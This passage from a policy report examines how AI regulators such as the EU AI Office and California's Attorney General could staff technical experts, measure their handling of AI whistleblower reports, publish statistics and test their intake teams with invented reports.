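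| Breadth | Almost any subject | The few fields in which the team works |

At invented rates of €150 an hour for an outside biologist and €120,000 a year for a permanent one, hiring becomes cheaper above 800 hours of work a year (120,000 ÷ 150). The authority in the earlier example, with 60 assessments a year, needed a biologist for only 160 hours, which would cost €24,000 at the outside rate. A model evaluator would be busy with nearly every technical report and should be on the staff.

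The calculation leaves out the time needed to find the expert, check their interests and agree on a contract. If this takes an official 30 hours for a ten-hour assignment, hiring the outside expert is poor value. A list of vetted people with signed confidentiality agreements spreads this work over many cases. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest standard contracts so that evaluators and companies don't have to draft a new one each time.

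Permanent staff are a better choice than outside experts for reading new reports, handling emergencies and examining records that could identify the source. They can also connect a report with one that arrived six months earlier, which an expert hired for a single case cannot do. An authority that sends every technical report outside because it has no specialists exposes its sources most often and has nobody who can tell whether the answers make sense.

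Outside experts are more useful when the subject is rare, when staff disagree, or when everyone on the team has worked for the company concerned. They are also valuable late in a case. By the time the AI Office is ready to accuse the company of misleading the public about version 2, it can rely on records it obtained from the company itself. It can show an independent biologist far more than it could in the first week, with much less risk to the tester.

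## Checking whether the system works

An authority that has hired evaluators and vetted outside biologists still has to check whether serious reports reach these experts in time. The number of reports it receives is the easiest figure to publish, but that depends mostly on things other than how well the authority assesses reports.

### Why the number of reports is a poor measure

An authority that receives only six reports in a year can't tell from that number why there were so few. The companies may have behaved well, or employees may have seen problems but not trusted the authority or not known about the channel. An anonymous survey could help separate these explanations by asking employees whether they know about the channel, have had a concern worth reporting, and would expect anyone to act on it.

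The number of reports can also rise without any change in wrongdoing. The European Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints about the EU administration, dealt with 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than in 2024. It believes part of the increase came from AI tools suggesting the office to people looking for help. Inquiries rose only 19%, from 415 to 492, so the number of inquiries per 100 complaints fell from about 18 to 14.

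Something similar may happen in New York, where Attorney General Letitia James has publicly asked workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* tells companies to expect more whistleblowing as a result. If reports to her office doubled next year, the cause would more likely be her appeal than a doubling of misconduct.

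The total also depends on what an authority counts. Tastan Sevinc (2026) reports in *EU Commission records nearly 1,000 harassment-related complaints since 2024* that the Commission's confidential counsellors received 960 reports about alleged workplace harassment in about two years. The Commission receives only 20 to 25 formal complaints a year. The 960 include reports from witnesses, managers and alleged perpetrators, so several may concern the same incident.

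The AI Office could cause the same confusion if it published one total for the three channels that Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. Nobody could tell how many reports came from insiders and how many from the public or from companies that build on someone else's model.

### Better measures

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
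| Time to technical assessment | Days from receiving a report to a specialist's written judgement | An average can hide a long delay in one urgent case |
| Share assessed by a specialist | Of the reports that make a technical claim, the share that a qualified person assessed before the authority closed them | Intake staff decide which reports count as technical |
| Reversals on review | Of a random sample of closed reports, the share on which a second reviewer reaches a different decision | Reviewers may be reluctant to contradict a colleague |
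| Share referred elsewhere | Of all reports, the share sent to another authority | The other authority may do nothing |
| Outcomes | The number of reports that led to an investigation, a correction or a penalty | A danger that a company quietly fixes may leave no record |
| Reporters' satisfaction | Of the whistleblowers who answer a survey, the share who think the authority handled their report well | Few may answer, and a polite official can still make the wrong decision |

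Time to technical assessment matters because a specialist might still not have read the whistleblower's evidence when the AI Office has met every deadline that eucrim reports. The authority should publish the longest wait and the number of reports still waiting as well as the average, which can hide a long delay. If it assesses nine reports in 10 days each and a tenth, about an imminent release, in 100 days, the average is 19 days. If it calculates the average while the tenth report is still waiting, and counts only finished assessments, the average is 10 days.

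An authority can easily overstate, by accident, the share of technical reports that a specialist assessed. If a generalist files the tester's report about version 2 as a documentation error, it is left out of the calculation, and the authority can publish a figure of 100% in good faith even though no specialist read the report. A specialist should therefore read a random sample of the reports that intake staff labelled non-technical.

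Reviewers should not know the first decision when they make their own. They should also review a random sample of cases, not only those in which the whistleblower objected, since a discouraged person may never object. If an authority has closed 200 reports and reviewers reverse 2 in a sample of 40, the best estimate is that about 10 of the 200 decisions were wrong.

Fines are the most visible outcome, but they may be rare at first. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement. A company might also respond to a routine request for records by testing version 2 properly. That would satisfy the tester, but the AI Office could hardly tell the public that a whistleblower had prompted the request. The Institute for Law & AI finds it unclear what consequences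 employees' reports will have in California. The state's Attorney General should therefore record what happened after a warning that involved no violation, for example whether another agency took it up.

Surveys of whistleblowers often rely on very few people. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) describes interviews by the VoiceGuard project in six EU countries. In Luxembourg, 80% of respondents felt that their report had received professional treatment and 60% felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. But the project interviewed only 16 whistleblowers in total, and the Luxembourg percentages would match four out of five people and three out of five. An AI authority could ask every whistleblower the same short questions through its secure inbox, but it should publish the number of replies with the results.

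An authority should publish these measures together, because it can improve one at the expense of another. For example, it could speed up its own assessments by referring every difficult report elsewhere on the first day. Ganz and Koch want authorities to publish anonymised data on the number of cases, their outcomes and the time taken to process them. This would be a good start, but the data wouldn't show whether anyone with the right expertise had read the reports.

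### What authorities have to publish

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (consolidated version on EUR-Lex, 2024) requires national authorities to review their procedures at least once every three years, covering how they receive and follow up reports. They must consider their own experience and that of other authorities. AI companies release new models much more often than every three years, so an AI authority would do better to review its procedures annually.

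Member states must also send the Commission yearly statistics on how many reports their authorities received, how many investigations and proceedings followed, and how these ended. They must include the financial damage and the money recovered if anyone has worked out those figures. The duty applies only to statistics that are available centrally, so a country where each regulator keeps its own records may have nothing to send.

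These statistics suit fraud better than AI safety. The tester's report would count as one more report and perhaps one more investigation, but it would probably add nothing to the figure for financial damage. The statistics also would not show whether a model evaluator had read the report.

The Commission's July 2024 report on the Directive, *COM(2024)269 EU* (EU Monitor, 2024), did not cover how the Directive works in practice because meaningful information was lacking, according to JD Supra. A fuller assessment was due by 17 December 2025. But the Commission was still collecting answers to its questionnaire until 22 April 2026, according to *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026). Nowers expected the final report by the end of that year.

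She also cites Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, which found that authorities are processing few formally recognised whistleblower reports. It suggests that the reasons include limited awareness, narrow legal interpretation and poor access to advice. Better data would help test these explanations. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calls for data on procedures, outcomes and follow-up to be systematically collected and published (EESC's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*).

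The Directive is addressed to the member states, so its rules on statistics and review do not directly bind the AI Office. The Office could still choose to publish figures, just as it has voluntarily accepted the Directive's confidentiality standards. The Commission already covers whistleblower tips in its annual report on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, according to MLex's *Enforcement of DMA in 2024 detailed by EU in annual report* (2025).

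California's SB 53 is more specific. The Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports. The first is due on 1 January 2027. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, each annual report must cover reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous one. Reports that have not been reviewed can be left out, so the Attorney General should also publish the number received.

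The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security. These exceptions are sensible, especially while there are few reports. If the Attorney General's report mentioned a single concern about a biological-weapons evaluation, the company might guess which tester had raised it. The Attorney General could write "fewer than five" instead of an exact number and group subjects more broadly. But very broad exceptions could leave the public with little information, and outsiders cannot get the missing details through public records requests, because SB 53 exempts employees' reports from them.

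In August 2026, neither the AI Office nor California appeared to have published figures on AI whistleblower reports. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains how to submit a report but does not give the number received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which tracks the Attorney General's reporting duty, listed no filed report that month, though the first was not yet due.

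### A test with 20 invented reports

An authority can test its intake team before it receives any real reports. For example, outside specialists could write 20 invented reports and agree that 10 of them need a technical assessment. One of those 10 could be the tester's report. Another could be a long complaint about a rude manager that mentions, near the end, that he deleted the results of failed safety tests. The other 10 could include a report full of alarming jargon that describes an ordinary software fault.

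The intake team and a second group of independent specialists then sort all 20 reports separately, without seeing the answers. The second group is useful because a low score from the intake team alone could also mean that the reports were badly written.

Suppose the intake team forwards 7 of the 10 serious reports and 4 of the 10 others, which makes 13 correct decisions out of 20. The specialists forward 9 serious reports and 2 others, which makes 17.

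| | Specialists right | Specialists wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake team right | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Intake team wrong | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 20 |

The scores of 65% and 85% are only weak evidence that the specialists are better. The two groups differed on just six reports, and the specialists were right on five of them. If both groups were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in about 22% of such tests.

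The intake team's ability to recognise serious reports is just as uncertain. Its result of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval). Even a perfect result would not show that the team rarely misses serious reports, because a team that misses one in five has about an 11% chance of recognising all 10 (0.8^10).

If a larger test of 200 reports produced the same percentages, the range for the intake team's overall score would narrow from about 41–85% to 58–72%, and chance would no longer plausibly explain the specialists' lead. But at two hours per report, the intake team would need 400 hours, two thirds of the time that first readings take the authority in the earlier staffing example each year.

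A practical compromise is to test the team on 20 reports every quarter and combine the results. If the team recognised 28 of the 40 serious reports in a year, its true recognition rate would probably be between 53% and 83%. This estimate assumes that the staff and the difficulty of the reports stay much the same.

A single test of 20 reports is more useful for finding mistakes than for grading the team. If all three missed reports depended on how many attempts the testers gave a model, the manager knows what to cover in the next training session. The two reports that both groups got wrong are also worth rechecking, because the people who wrote them may have marked the wrong answer as correct.

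The intake team will probably do worse on real reports than on invented ones. Staff read more carefully when they know someone is testing them, and a specialist's invented report is likely to be clearer than a few paragraphs from a frightened employee. To make the test more realistic, the authority could send some of the invented reports through its ordinary anonymous channel without telling the team which ones they are. A senior official would have to know which reports are invented, so that nobody contacts a company about a danger that doesn't exist.

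### Doubt among past whistleblowers

The test can't show whether employees would bring their concerns to the authority. Beri and Baker provide some evidence on this from people who did speak up. Their 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries and come from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers.

For each case, Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on interviews, news articles and academic sources, which they used to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and how the person reported it. They preferred to leave a field empty if the evidence was thin. They do not mention having a second person classify the cases independently, which would have been a useful check on judgements about people's motives.

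One field records whether the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report. Beri and Baker found such doubt in 12 cases and no such doubt in 5, and could not tell in the other 13. The share of whistleblowers with doubts is therefore between 40% (12 of 30), if none of the 13 had doubts, and 83% (25 of 30), if all of them did. The 17 clear cases alone give 71%, which may be too high because journalists are probably more likely to mention a whistleblower's doubts than their absence.

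The 40–83% range allows for missing information but not for the small sample. Adding sampling error at both ends widens it to about 25–93%. Both ranges apply only to the kind of case that gets onto these lists.

Fame could distort the result in either direction. The lists leave out people who kept quiet because they doubted a report would achieve anything, which makes doubt look rarer than it is. But some cases, such as that of Markopolos, one of the 30, become famous because an authority ignored a good warning, which would make doubt look more common than it is. Fame probably also helps explain why only four of the 30 sought anonymity, since a news story is more appealing when it names someone.

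Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nobody will act. Beri and Baker's data neither confirm nor refute this. Beri and Baker found social pressure in 14 cases, fear of retaliation in 13 and doubt that anyone would act in 12, but at least nine cases were unclear for each factor.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office be well staffed, partly because people have less reason to report if true reports lead to no action. This is plausible, but their study can't prove that more staff would produce more reports. Everyone in the sample had reported something, so the study can't compare them with employees who stayed silent. It also didn't compare well-staffed authorities with poorly staffed ones. Even that comparison could mislead, because a large regulator may also be better known or pay rewards. The SEC, which pays rewards, receives tens of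 thousands of tips a year even though critics consider its whistleblower office understaffed.

A stronger study would follow several similar authorities over time, only some of which add specialists. The AI Office's planned recruitment in 2027 could be part of such a study if the Office records its figures before the new staff arrive. Researchers would still have to allow for publicity. Protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began only in August 2026, so many employees may first hear of the channel in the same year the specialists start work.
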